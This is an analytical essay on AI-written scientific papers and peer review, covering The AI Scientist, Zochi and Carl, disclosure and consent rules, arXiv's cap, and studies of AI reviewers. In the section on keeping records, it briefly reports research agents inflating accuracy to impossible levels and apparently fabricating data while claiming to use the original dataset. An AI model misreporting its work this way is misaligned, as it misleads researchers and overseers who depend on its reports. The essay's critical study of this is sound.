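where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The system used a type of network called an LSTM, which reads an expression such as "3+4" one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory, the hidden state, after each symbol. According to the paper, the penalty was the average squared change in the hidden state from one symbol to the next, so that training would favour small, gradual changes. The system tested this on simple arithmetic and reported that the penalty did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

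The team then examined the code and found that the penalty applied to the embeddings instead of the hidden state, which made it a different experiment. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the network processes it. Penalising differences between neighbouring embeddings pulls the representations of "3", "+" and "4" towards one another. If anything, this makes the symbols harder to tell apart, so it is not surprising that the penalty failed to help.

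A more serious fault was that the test set overlapped with the training set. The paper states that the network was tested on 200 expressions "not seen during training", but the code drew the training and test expressions at random from the same small set without checking for duplicates. When the team generated the data again ten times, it found that about 57 per cent of the test set also appeared in the training set.

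The real overlap between the training and test data was probably almost total. The team's check used the digits 1 to 9 and two operators, which allow only 162 different expressions (9 × 9 × 2), so 1,000 random training examples would include practically all of them. The lower figure may come from counting each repeated test expression only once, since a random test set of 200 contains about 115 different expressions, or 57.5 per cent. Even with four operators, the training data would cover about 95 per cent of the possible expressions. The experiment therefore could not show whether the penalty helps with new combinations, which was the question it was meant to answer.

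Other mistakes were visible in the paper itself. It credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. An appendix stated that adding an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on particular parts of its input, made little difference, but the graph beside it showed the network scoring 100 per cent with attention and about 85 per cent without it.

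Two of the three reviewers let the team publish their reviews. Both asked for a broader set of experiments, and one also wanted a clearer reason to expect the penalty to work. Neither mentioned the graph or the reused test questions. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 liked the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state, though the code never did this. The other gave it a 6 but reported low confidence, which on the workshop's form means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

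The reviewers don't deserve all the blame, because they could not have discovered from the text that the penalty applied to the wrong quantity or that the test questions were not new. Their scores showed that the manuscript read like a reasonable workshop paper. Checking whether its result was correct required examining the code, which the developers did.

These errors matter more because the workshop welcomes negative results. Sakana AI expected some criticism for choosing it, and argued in its announcement that science suffers when researchers publish only their successes. That is true, but a faulty experiment can also produce a negative result, and a reviewer reading a four-page paper can't easily tell whether an idea failed or was never properly tested.

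### How much one success in three shows

According to the 2025 report, the team wanted to find out whether the system could produce "at least one paper that survives peer review", not how often it could. The experiment succeeded by that standard. But most readers will want to know how good the system is, and three papers are very little evidence of that.

Suppose that each of the system's papers has the same chance, p, of getting past the reviewers, independently of the others. A 95 per cent confidence interval leaves out the values of p that would make the actual result very surprising. At the bottom of the interval, there is only a 2.5 per cent chance of getting one or more successes in three:

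1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.008

At the top, there is only a 2.5 per cent chance of getting one success or none:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.906

The interval runs from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent, so the result is compatible with a system whose papers almost always fail and with one whose papers do better than the average human submission to this workshop.

Getting at least one of three papers accepted is also fairly easy. If each paper had only a 30 per cent chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would still be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. At the workshop's average acceptance rate of 70 per cent, the probability would be 97 per cent, and about two of the three papers would be accepted on average. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the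 University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that a "mediocre graduate student" could surely get one paper in three accepted at a place that takes 70 per cent.

Even this wide interval applies only to papers the researchers picked by hand. To measure the system's own success rate, they would have had to submit a random sample of its papers, which would have taken far more of the reviewers' time.

Jeff Clune, the UBC computer scientist who led the project, estimated that the system produced a passable paper for around $140. If that is the price of a single run, it excludes the cost of the discarded attempts and of the hours that researchers spent reading manuscripts and checking code.

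### The blind part and the sponsored part

The reviewers used the workshop's ordinary scale and did not know which papers came from the AI Scientist. This kept Sakana AI's reputation from raising the scores and made it hard for prejudice against machines to lower them. The reviewers also rejected two of the AI Scientist's three papers, so acceptance was not automatic.

Reviewers who disliked the idea of AI-written papers could opt out. If many did, the remaining reviewers may have been friendlier than usual, even with blinding. But those who stayed knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, which may have made them more suspicious of anything that looked odd.

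The developers handled almost everything around the scoring. They chose the workshop, negotiated with its organisers, selected the papers and announced the result. According to the *Nature* paper's list of contributions, Robert Lange "organized the workshop communication process" and adapted the system to the workshop, several authors read the AI's papers to choose the submissions, and David Ha oversaw "the public communication process". Six of the eight authors work for or advise Sakana AI. Clune is not paid by the company.

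In Callon's terms, the team had enrolled the conference leaders, the workshop organisers and an ethics board before any reviewer opened a paper. This does not mean the team rigged the result. Asking permission was considerate, and none of these allies could give the paper a score of 7. But a graduate student who submits to a workshop does not usually have its organisers as partners in an experiment, or a company ready to announce the paper's score of 6.33.

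Sakana AI also supplied most of the evidence against its own result. It released the papers with critical comments in the margins and reported the overlap in the data, the misdescribed penalty and the wrong citation. With the A-Lab's claims, outsiders had to do much of this work. Sakana AI did it at the start, which makes its account more trustworthy, though its headlines were less careful than its notes. TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*, an early press report, said the claim was not necessarily untrue but came with caveats, most of which were in the company's own announcement.

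### What *Nature* accepted

*Nature* received the developers' paper in July 2025, accepted it in February 2026 and published it on 25 March. At least four referees reviewed it. The paper was by eight named people and described how a system works and what happened when they tested it. Whether a penalty on embeddings helps a network with arithmetic was a minor matter in the review.

In an editorial, which the Gambian newspaper The Point reprinted as *AI scientists are changing research* (2026), *Nature*'s editors called the paper's central finding "perhaps, an unusually underwhelming" one and explained that they had been interested in how the work was done. In their view, researchers need to know how such systems work and where they fail in order to judge their likely effect on science. That would have been a good reason to publish a description of the AI Scientist even if the workshop had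 rejected all three papers.

*Nature*'s review process was also more demanding than the workshop's. The workshop had no formal stage for authors to answer criticism, which suited the AI Scientist because the system cannot yet do this. At *Nature*, the human authors were accountable to their peers in the way that Merton described, and they had to revise their paper. According to the editorial, they wrote more about the system's weaknesses and about ethical questions, and they toned down the claim to have automated the whole research process, since people had helped to choose the most promising outputs.

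The *Nature* paper calls the workshop result "an example" of an AI-generated paper getting through peer review, while the longer version that the team posted in June 2026 still calls it "the first instance". The *Nature* paper also keeps some grand language. It describes peer review as perhaps the "ultimate and fairest test" of the system, which is too strong a description for review at a workshop that accepts 70 per cent of submissions, and it ends by announcing "the dawn of a new era".

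The sponsors' publicity was bolder still. UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) told readers that the system can carry out research from beginning to end "all without the assistance of humans", two days after *Nature*'s editors had drawn attention to the human filtering. Sakana AI called the workshop experiment the "Turing Test" of science and pointed out that the paper had scored higher than 55 per cent of the human-written ones. In July the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) was again describing the result as the first of its kind. (Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, had made similar claims in 2025 for papers with more human involvement.)

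Maria Liakata, an outside expert who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Scientific American that the approach was "without any real novelty". Clune himself said that the AI's papers were "okay but not great", and that some of the ideas seemed creative but the system struggled to carry them out. An earlier version of the AI Scientist provided a little evidence for his view of the ideas when it proposed a study much like one that a human team later carried out better and published in a physics journal. The developers call this an anecdote, which is fair given how many ideas the system has generated.

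Neither the workshop nor *Nature* gave other scientists a reason to rely on the finding about compositional regularisation. In their supplement, the developers themselves advise against taking the content of the system's papers "at face value" and suggest treating them as hints of ideas that researchers might follow up. By the definition of acceptance used here, the manuscript was judged good enough to publish at a workshop but not reliable enough to build on.

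Readers of second-hand accounts could easily miss this. The day after *Nature* published the paper, Sachs (2026), in *AI researchers are coming*, a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, said that an automated researcher had produced a paper that "meets scientific standards". By June, Nair (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Set to Reimagine Science?*, a blog post for a company that sells editing services to researchers, was calling the AI Scientist the first autonomous system "to have its work published in Nature". The system's own work was a withdrawn workshop paper, and the *Nature* paper was by Chris Lu, Cong Lu and six other people.

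## Papers submitted without the organisers' consent, and the rules that followed

Sakana AI had permission for its experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the papers were AI-generated. Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, submitted AI-generated papers to workshops at the same conference, ICLR 2025, without telling the organisers, and the workshops accepted several of them. The companies' announcements started an argument about whether it is acceptable to test AI systems on reviewers without their consent. Since then, conferences and the preprint server arXiv have had to decide who is responsible for an AI-generated paper.

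### Zochi and Carl

One of the workshop papers by Intology's system, Zochi, proposed a way to improve a language model at one skill without making it worse at others. According to CSPaper's forum post *AI-authored papers*, Zochi produced the paper within a week and the reviewers gave it scores of 7, 6 and 7.

Intology then submitted a Zochi paper on safety weaknesses in language models to ACL, the leading conference on language processing, which accepted it for its main proceedings in 2025. ACL had accepted 21.3 per cent of submissions the year before, while Intology puts the rate for the ICLR workshops at 60 to 70 per cent. The paper received a meta-review score of 4, which Intology says put it in the top 8.2 per cent of submissions.

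Intology announced that Zochi had passed peer review "independently", and that people had given it only a general research topic. But Intology's staff made the figures, formatted the citations, corrected the writing, checked all the results and code, and wrote the replies to the reviewers without the system's help. The replies matter most because ACL lets authors answer criticism before the meta-review, so people defended the paper when this could still affect the decision. Intology also chose this paper because it thought the work valuable enough to publish, and does not say how many others Zochi had produced.

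Autoscience's system, Carl, had three of its four papers accepted, in ICLR's Tiny Papers track according to AI News (2025). Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) confirms that the reviewers of the four papers did not know that Carl was an AI system. People told Carl at certain points whether to continue or stop, corrected its citations and formatting, reviewed its code and reran its experiments. An improved version of Carl later wrote a full-length workshop paper, and Autoscience reported only small edits to its citations and formatting.

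Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*, reports that Autoscience compared its three acceptances out of four with Sakana AI's one out of three. The comparison means very little. If all seven papers were equally good and four were accepted by chance, Carl would have at least three of the four acceptances in 13 of the 35 possible combinations, or 37 per cent of the time. Autoscience made a better argument when it pointed out that Carl's papers had gone through meta-review, which Sakana AI's organisers skipped.

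### The complaint about unpaid reviewers

Peer reviewers are mostly volunteers, who review papers partly because they need others to review theirs. Some academics complained publicly that the companies were using this unpaid labour to evaluate and advertise their products without asking the reviewers.

The companies' statements support the point about advertising. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building". Intology's ACL announcement included a sign-up form for a trial of its product. When Autoscience raised $14 million in March 2026, *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* (Buntz, 2026) opened with the company's claim that Carl was the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research.

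In defence, Cowan said that human scientists build credibility the same way, and that the papers also contribute to the scientific community. Intology argued that people should judge intellectual contributions "by their substance rather than their source", which is almost exactly Merton's norm of universalism. It added that it had sent ACL only one paper to avoid overwhelming the review process.

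Cowan is right that human authors also benefit from reviewers' work, and universities publicise their staff's papers too. But Cowan also called the workshop papers "a demonstration that this kind of automated research is possible", so the reviewers were part of an experiment on the system. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes a protocol that let Sakana AI's reviewers decline such papers, and Carl's reviewers seem to have been owed the same choice. Universalism does little to support the companies' case, because it concerns how scientists should judge a claim, not whether they must agree to review it.

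The amount of work involved in 2025 was small, but Cowan hopes to run hundreds of thousands of automated researchers and admitted that Autoscience sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read. If a company submitted papers at that rate, volunteer reviewers could be the first people to read them.

### How much an AI label changes a reviewer's judgement

Labelling AI-generated papers is the obvious remedy, but a label could bias reviewers. If they mark a paper down because a machine wrote it, authors do better by hiding it. How serious this is depends on the size of the penalty.

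The closest experiment used AI reviewers instead of human ones. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, which requires every paper to have a section on AI use, and rewrote only that section. In one version the authors declared no AI use. In others they declared using it for polishing the writing, for coding or for research advice. In the two versions with the most AI use, they declared either that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and drafted the paper while they reviewed each step, or that AI had done everything. Six AI models rated the papers from 0 to 10, and each model read every version it received two times.

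The statements about writing, coding and advice made no significant difference. Compared with the "no AI" statement, they changed the average rating by between −0.07 and +0.13 points. The two stronger statements had these effects when the models gave a rating without first writing a review:

| AI reviewer | An agent planned and ran the experiments | AI did all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.52 |
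| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | −0.42 |

All the penalties in the last column are statistically significant. In the middle column, only those from Argon, Sonnet and Jev are.

Even a small average penalty can matter near the acceptance threshold. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer rated the papers and the best 27.4 per cent were accepted, matching ICLR's acceptance rate in 2026. They then added a disclosure to one accepted paper at a time, stating that an agent had run its experiments. Some papers would have been rejected anyway, because the reviewers' ratings vary from one reading to the next. Where the effect was statistically significant, disclosure led to the rejection of a further 8 to 18 per cent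 of the accepted papers.

Leysen and colleagues acknowledge that "AI did all the work" was the only statement of AI use in which the authors did not take responsibility for the content. The AI reviewers may have penalised it so heavily partly for that reason.

Human reviewers could behave differently. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested the effect of an AI-use statement alone on reviewers, and the related studies they summarise disagree. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. According to Altay and Gilardi (2024), the label "AI-generated" does harm mainly when readers take it to mean full automation. But Akpinar and colleagues (2026) found no penalty when they showed machine-learning experts three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one generated by a language model and one edited by a model.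 Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and most often chose the edited version. However, these experts were judging only abstracts, and were not deciding whether to accept a paper.

Many authors seem to avoid the risk by saying nothing. He and Bu (2026), also cited by Leysen and colleagues, found that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. (Leysen and colleagues disclose that Claude helped to design their experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text, and that they reviewed every step.)

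Organisers can get consent without labelling individual papers. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part without knowing whether they will receive the drug, much as Sakana AI's reviewers did. That arrangement suits an agreed experiment with three papers better than a conference with thousands of submissions. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences collect statements about AI use but hide them from AI reviewers, and organisers could hide them from human reviewers too. But a reviewer who knows an agent ran the experiments has a good reason to check the code more closely. Leysen and colleagues would like doubts to lead to such scrutiny instead of a lower score, but reviewers who never see the statement will not have those doubts.

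### Who must answer for a paper

Journals ruled on AI authorship before Zochi or Carl existed. In January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release, *Nature* announced that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a model cannot be. *Science* also refused AI authors. Intology's practice was consistent with these bans. It listed people as authors on the ACL paper and recommends naming AI systems only in the acknowledgements.

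Aaron Schein, who helped to organise the workshop that reviewed Sakana AI's papers, told Scientific American that nobody could take away the power to generate papers with AI. The rules that ICLR's programme chairs published in August 2025 for the 2026 main conference allow authors to use language models, but authors must disclose any use both in the paper and on the submission form. They are responsible for everything in the paper, including a model's mistakes. Even if a model produced all of the research, ICLR would "still require a human author for accountability".

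In November 2025, after complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would reject, without further review, papers whose authors had used language models extensively and not disclosed it. Detection software would flag suspicious papers, but because it makes mistakes, the organisers would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. By the end of the process, ICLR had rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without further review for violations of all kinds.

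This kind of enforcement catches careless authors more easily than secretive ones. A company that checks its system's code and citations, as Intology and Autoscience say they did, could leave out the disclosure with little risk of being caught. The rules also address only part of the academics' complaint. Reviewers now have a right to know that a language model did the work, but the policy does not mention a right to decline the paper.

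### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post most of their papers on arXiv before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions, and AI has greatly increased their work. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) gives the number of papers submitted in September of three different years:

| September | Submissions |
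|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 |
| 2024 | 20,569 |
| 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The submissions of September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

arXiv first increased the penalties for carelessness. In July 2026 CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. The evidence has to be beyond dispute, such as citations of papers that do not exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

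On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to need a limit, and moderators dealt individually with those who did.

The limit did not reduce submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 in October, or about 1,355 a day, compared with 1,345 a day in September. Growth had slowed, but one month is too short to tell whether the limit was the reason. Most researchers never write three papers in a month, and those who do may be able to get round the rule. It applies to the person who submits the paper, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out, so members of a large collaboration can take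 turns submitting.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing. Avasthi also argues that research done with AI agents is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. The objection describes the limit's effect fairly, since someone with three sound results in a month has to hold one back, while someone else can post two worthless papers every month. But moderators are in short supply, and without a limit the fastest producers would take up most of their time.

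### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, which researchers at Stanford organised in October 2025, avoided the dispute over consent by making AI systems both the main authors and the reviewers. Readers knew the papers were AI-written, and the human authors had no reason to hide what the AI had done. The conference received more than 300 submissions from 28 countries, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

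According to Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*, three AI reviewers rated each paper from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and an AI agent audited the code. The conference also graded how much of the work people had done at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing the experiments, analysing the data and writing. The grades ran from A, for more than 95 per cent human involvement, to D, for more than 95 per cent AI, and produced an overall score out of 12. Readers cannot compare Zochi's independence with Carl's, as grades like these would allow, because Intology and Autoscience described the human share only in general terms.

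Acceptance at a conference with AI reviewers, such as Agents4Science, probably does less for a company's reputation than acceptance at ACL, because scientists trust human reviewers more. Even an Agents4Science organiser told Stanford HAI that using AI in peer review "comes down to accountability", with people still making the final decisions.

### Can records replace a human signature?

The journals and ICLR all assume in their rules that somebody must be accountable for a paper and that an AI system cannot be. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, explains why. Scientists cannot fully describe how they reached an idea, and nobody can reconstruct it by examining their brain cells. Other scientists still accept their explanations because anyone can ask follow-up questions, and because people lose credibility for unreliable explanations and can be excluded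 for cheating. An AI agent has no career to damage, and its answers may not reflect how it reached the result.

Conferences and arXiv penalise people, but no comparable penalty could make Carl more careful next time. In 2026 ICML, another major machine-learning conference, rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, because reviewers connected with them had broken the rules on using language models (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

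A signature still does not guarantee that the person signing has checked the work. Cowan's staff could sign papers they had never had time to read. The threat of a penalty is also strongest for mistakes that are easy to prove. An invented reference can lead to a year's suspension from arXiv, but nobody is likely to punish a leak of test questions into the training data, like the one in The AI Scientist's paper, unless someone reads the code. A suspension could also ruin a doctoral student's year but might have little effect on a company with $14 million and several employees who can submit papers.

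Mo proposes using detailed records of an AI system's work to constrain it, as reputation and sanctions constrain people. Software would log every prompt, output and decision, and link each conclusion to the experiments and data behind it. Programs would check these records for consistency, and people would inspect random samples and anything suspicious. The most important claims would get a full human review.

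Some evidence suggests that such records would help. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested The AI Scientist-v2 and another research system, Agent Laboratory. As Undark reports, The AI Scientist-v2 sometimes reported 95 or even 100 per cent accuracy on a task where the researchers had added enough noise to the data to make such accuracy impossible. Both systems also seem to have sometimes made up data, while their papers stated that they had used the original dataset. According to Mo, the researchers needed the logs and code to detect these faults, which are easy to miss in the finished paper. Shah wants journals and conferences to audit the logs and code.

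Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, has built a working system in which AI agents publish their data, analyses and arguments to a shared record. Nobody can alter the record, so agents can correct a mistake only by publishing something new. Each argument must include its assumptions, its evidence and the decision it is meant to inform. Pratt requires agents to state the decision because a claim may be reliable enough to justify a cheap follow-up experiment but far too uncertain for a recommendation to doctors.

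Symposium preserves what the agents publish, which may differ from what they did. Pratt concedes that an agent can fill in every required field and still ignore what the fields are for. An agent that invents a dataset could also invent its description. Mo's automatic logs are harder to falsify because the agent does not write them, but they are much longer, and somebody has to read them. If another AI system does the reading, its work needs checking too, and Mo concludes that the checking has to end with human judgement. Records also cost money to keep, may expose sensitive data, and could put small research groups at a disadvantage.

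Records cannot fully replace a human signatory, because they make it possible to find a mistake but don't give anyone the reason to look for it first that a person whose name is on the paper has. Mo wants each paper to name the person responsible for verifying each of the AI's contributions. That would be stricter than ICLR's rule, which requires only that the paper have a human author. It would also be hard to enforce without the logs, which Mo notes no major journal yet requires authors to submit.

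## How well peer review works as a test of AI-written papers

Because journals and conferences do not ask for an AI system's logs, reviewers must judge an AI-written paper mainly from its text. The reviewers who gave The AI Scientist's paper scores of 6, 7 and 6 missed a fault that made its main experiment useless. One paper is weak evidence about peer review in general, but several larger studies have measured how much reviewers agree and how well AI systems review papers.

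### What a reviewer can check

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) separates judging whether a paper is new and important from judging whether its claims are valid. Reviewers who know the field can often form a first opinion on novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure. Judging validity takes much longer, because the reviewer has to find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, identify unstated assumptions, and decide whether the evidence supports the claims. Ma argues that prose makes this harder because it turns a network of claims into a story. A human author usually had to work out how the claims connected before writing the story, but a language model can write it without doing so.

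Few reviewers go beyond the text. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. One of the scientists who took part was impressed that an AI reviewer had opened a paper's code, and admitted to not doing so regularly because it takes too long. About three quarters of the papers in the study came with code.

Reviewers may read even the text only lightly. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the review form that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS used in 2021. Reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or lower meant that the mathematics and other details "were not carefully checked", but reviewers who gave one could still recommend acceptance.

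CASP's assessors could compare each prediction with a measured structure. Peer reviewers have no equivalent to compare a paper with, so nobody can mark their verdicts right or wrong in the same way, but researchers can test whether a second group of reviewers would reach the same verdict.

### Two committees for the same papers

As programme chairs of NeurIPS 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues chose 10 per cent of the submissions at random and sent two copies of each to separate committees. Each committee had its own reviewers and area chair, a senior researcher who runs the discussion and recommends a decision. The authors knew that their paper had been duplicated, but the committees did not. The chairs asked the authors to answer each set of reviews independently.

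| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both committees accepted the paper | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted it | 203 |
| Neither accepted it (including 118 that the authors withdrew) | 580 |

The committees disagreed about 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0 per cent. If each committee had accepted 22.7 per cent of papers at random, they would have agreed on many rejections by luck and disagreed about only 35.1 per cent of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees did better than that, but their disagreement rate was still closer to chance than to zero. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6 per cent of the time.

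Much of this disagreement was about taste. The chairs later showed some of the committees the other side's reviews, and 48 per cent of the responses described the paper as a borderline case that could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted but the chairs considered fatally flawed. With a single committee, some of these could easily have been published. Four is a small number, but it excludes any paper with a fatal flaw that both committees missed.

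The experiment probably overstates the disagreement a little, because some authors put more effort into defending whichever copy had the better scores. But a smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014 gave almost the same result, with 49.5 per cent of accepted papers being rejected when reviewed a second time.

A stricter standard would not have made the decisions more reliable. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and agreed on only three. This is a reason not to infer too much from Intology's claim that Zochi's paper scored in the top 8.2 per cent at ACL.

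### The Automated Reviewer

The developers of The AI Scientist built the Automated Reviewer to score the system's papers. It gives a language model the PDF of a paper and the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines. The model writes five separate reviews, then acts as area chair and decides whether to accept the paper. The developers ran the reviewer on papers that people had submitted to ICLR and compared its decisions with the conference's. Yamada and colleagues conclude that it performs "on par with human reviewers".

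The developers' main evidence is a measure called balanced accuracy. Ordinary accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, can mislead when most papers are rejected. In the developers' sample from 2017 to 2024, a program that rejected every paper would have been right 65 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight by averaging the percentage of accepted papers that the judge also accepts and the percentage of rejected papers that it also rejects. A program that rejects everything scores 0 per cent on the first and 100 per cent on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as tossing a coin.

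| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Rejected papers that it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because the model could not have seen the decisions on them during training.

The figures in the human column come from the NeurIPS experiment. They leave out withdrawn papers, treat one committee's decisions as correct, and count the other committee's disagreements as errors. The second committee rejected 107 of the 206 papers that the first had accepted, and accepted 96 of the 558 that the first had rejected.

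On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer and the human committee have the same balanced accuracy but make opposite mistakes. The human committee was strict and rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer was lenient and accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. An acceptance by the human committee is therefore better evidence that a paper is good. If "good" means that the other judges accepted it, the human committee was 2.8 times as likely to accept a good paper as a bad one (48 per cent against 17), and the Automated Reviewer was only 1.6 times as likely (83 per cent against 52). The Automated Reviewer's rejections are more informative than its acceptances, so it would be more useful for screening out weak papers than for identifying strong ones.

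The developers also report that their program beat the human committee on the F1 score, by 0.67 to 0.49 on the 2025 papers. This score combines the share of a judge's acceptances that were correct with the share of good papers that the judge accepted, and leaves out correct rejections. It therefore favours lenient judges, especially in a sample with many good papers. ICLR had accepted about 44 per cent of the 2025 sample, so a program that accepted every paper would have scored about 0.61, which is also higher than the committee's score.

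Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not exact", because the human and automated figures come from different conferences. They had little choice, since ICLR is the only main machine-learning conference that publishes all its rejections. A stricter cut-off might correct the program's leniency, but researchers would have to test the program again with that change.

The developers of The AI Scientist also built the Automated Reviewer, and they used its scores to argue that The AI Scientist's papers improve when it runs on newer language models or has more computing time. They had checked the Automated Reviewer against ICLR's decisions, but those decisions were about papers written by people. Nobody has shown that it can tell good AI-written papers from bad ones, and it reads only the PDF, so it cannot find faults that show only in the code. Rising scores could mean that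 newer models do better research or that they write more convincing papers. The developers could separate these explanations by having people check the code of a random sample of the papers.

### Reviews written by AI

Many human reviewers already use language models for some of their work. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, estimated that AI fully wrote 15,899 of the reviews for ICLR 2026 and contributed to more than half. Emi's company, Pangram, sells software for detecting AI text, so it benefits from high estimates. The software labeled no human reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated, which suggests that false positives are rare, although Pangram ran this check itself.

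The AI-written reviews were longer than the others and gave higher scores. Emi takes this as a sign that reviewers were using AI to reach their verdicts as well as to word them. That is plausible, but hurried reviewers may be both more generous and more likely to use AI.

ICLR's chairs ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had marked as entirely AI-generated, so that they could consider this when judging a review's quality. These reviews were not thrown out automatically. ICML was stricter with reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. Agarwal and colleagues found that 506 of these reviewers had used them anyway, in 795 reviews, even though the check caught mainly careless cases.

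As a result, a company that submits an AI-written paper to human peer review may get an AI's opinion submitted under a person's name. Sakana AI, Intology and Autoscience all presented peer review as a test by human experts, which is now harder to assume.

### The case for AI reviewers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The system wrote all the AI reviews in under a day for less than $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

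Authors, reviewers and chairs gave 5,834 responses to a survey about the human and AI reviews. They preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead on finding technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to +2). They thought the AI reviews dwelt more on minor issues and contained more technical errors. Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from AI. The authors, who favored the AI reviews most, were comparing unscored AI reviews with human reviews that could get their papers rejected.

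Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A criticism passed if it was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. Of the criticisms made by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 60.0 per cent passed, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper and 36.2 per cent for the worst. The comparison may favour the AI reviewers because they could make at most five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers made almost nine on average, and a longer list is likely to include more minor points. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than those of the best human reviewers (86.2 per cent against 92.3).

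Newer results favour AI more strongly. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually good reviews by well-paid human experts, and the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 per cent of pairs. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, the judges were an AI model and former journal editors, who did not know which reviews were written by AI. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts this as a limited demonstration that AI can help to improve papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor. This distinction is sound, because a review can make many useful suggestions and still reach the wrong verdict.

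The best argument for using AI reviewers on AI-written papers is that they will read the code. In Kim and colleagues' study, AI reviewers opened the authors' files and found programming errors, leaks of test data, and methods that differed from those in the text. The AI Scientist's paper had the same kinds of faults.

### The case against

AI reviewers tend to notice the same things. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. Both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21.0 per cent of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3.1 per cent of pairs from two humans. A panel of three AI reviewers is therefore worth less than three independent opinions, because if one misses a fault, the others may well miss it too. If a similar model wrote the paper, it may also have missed the same faults.

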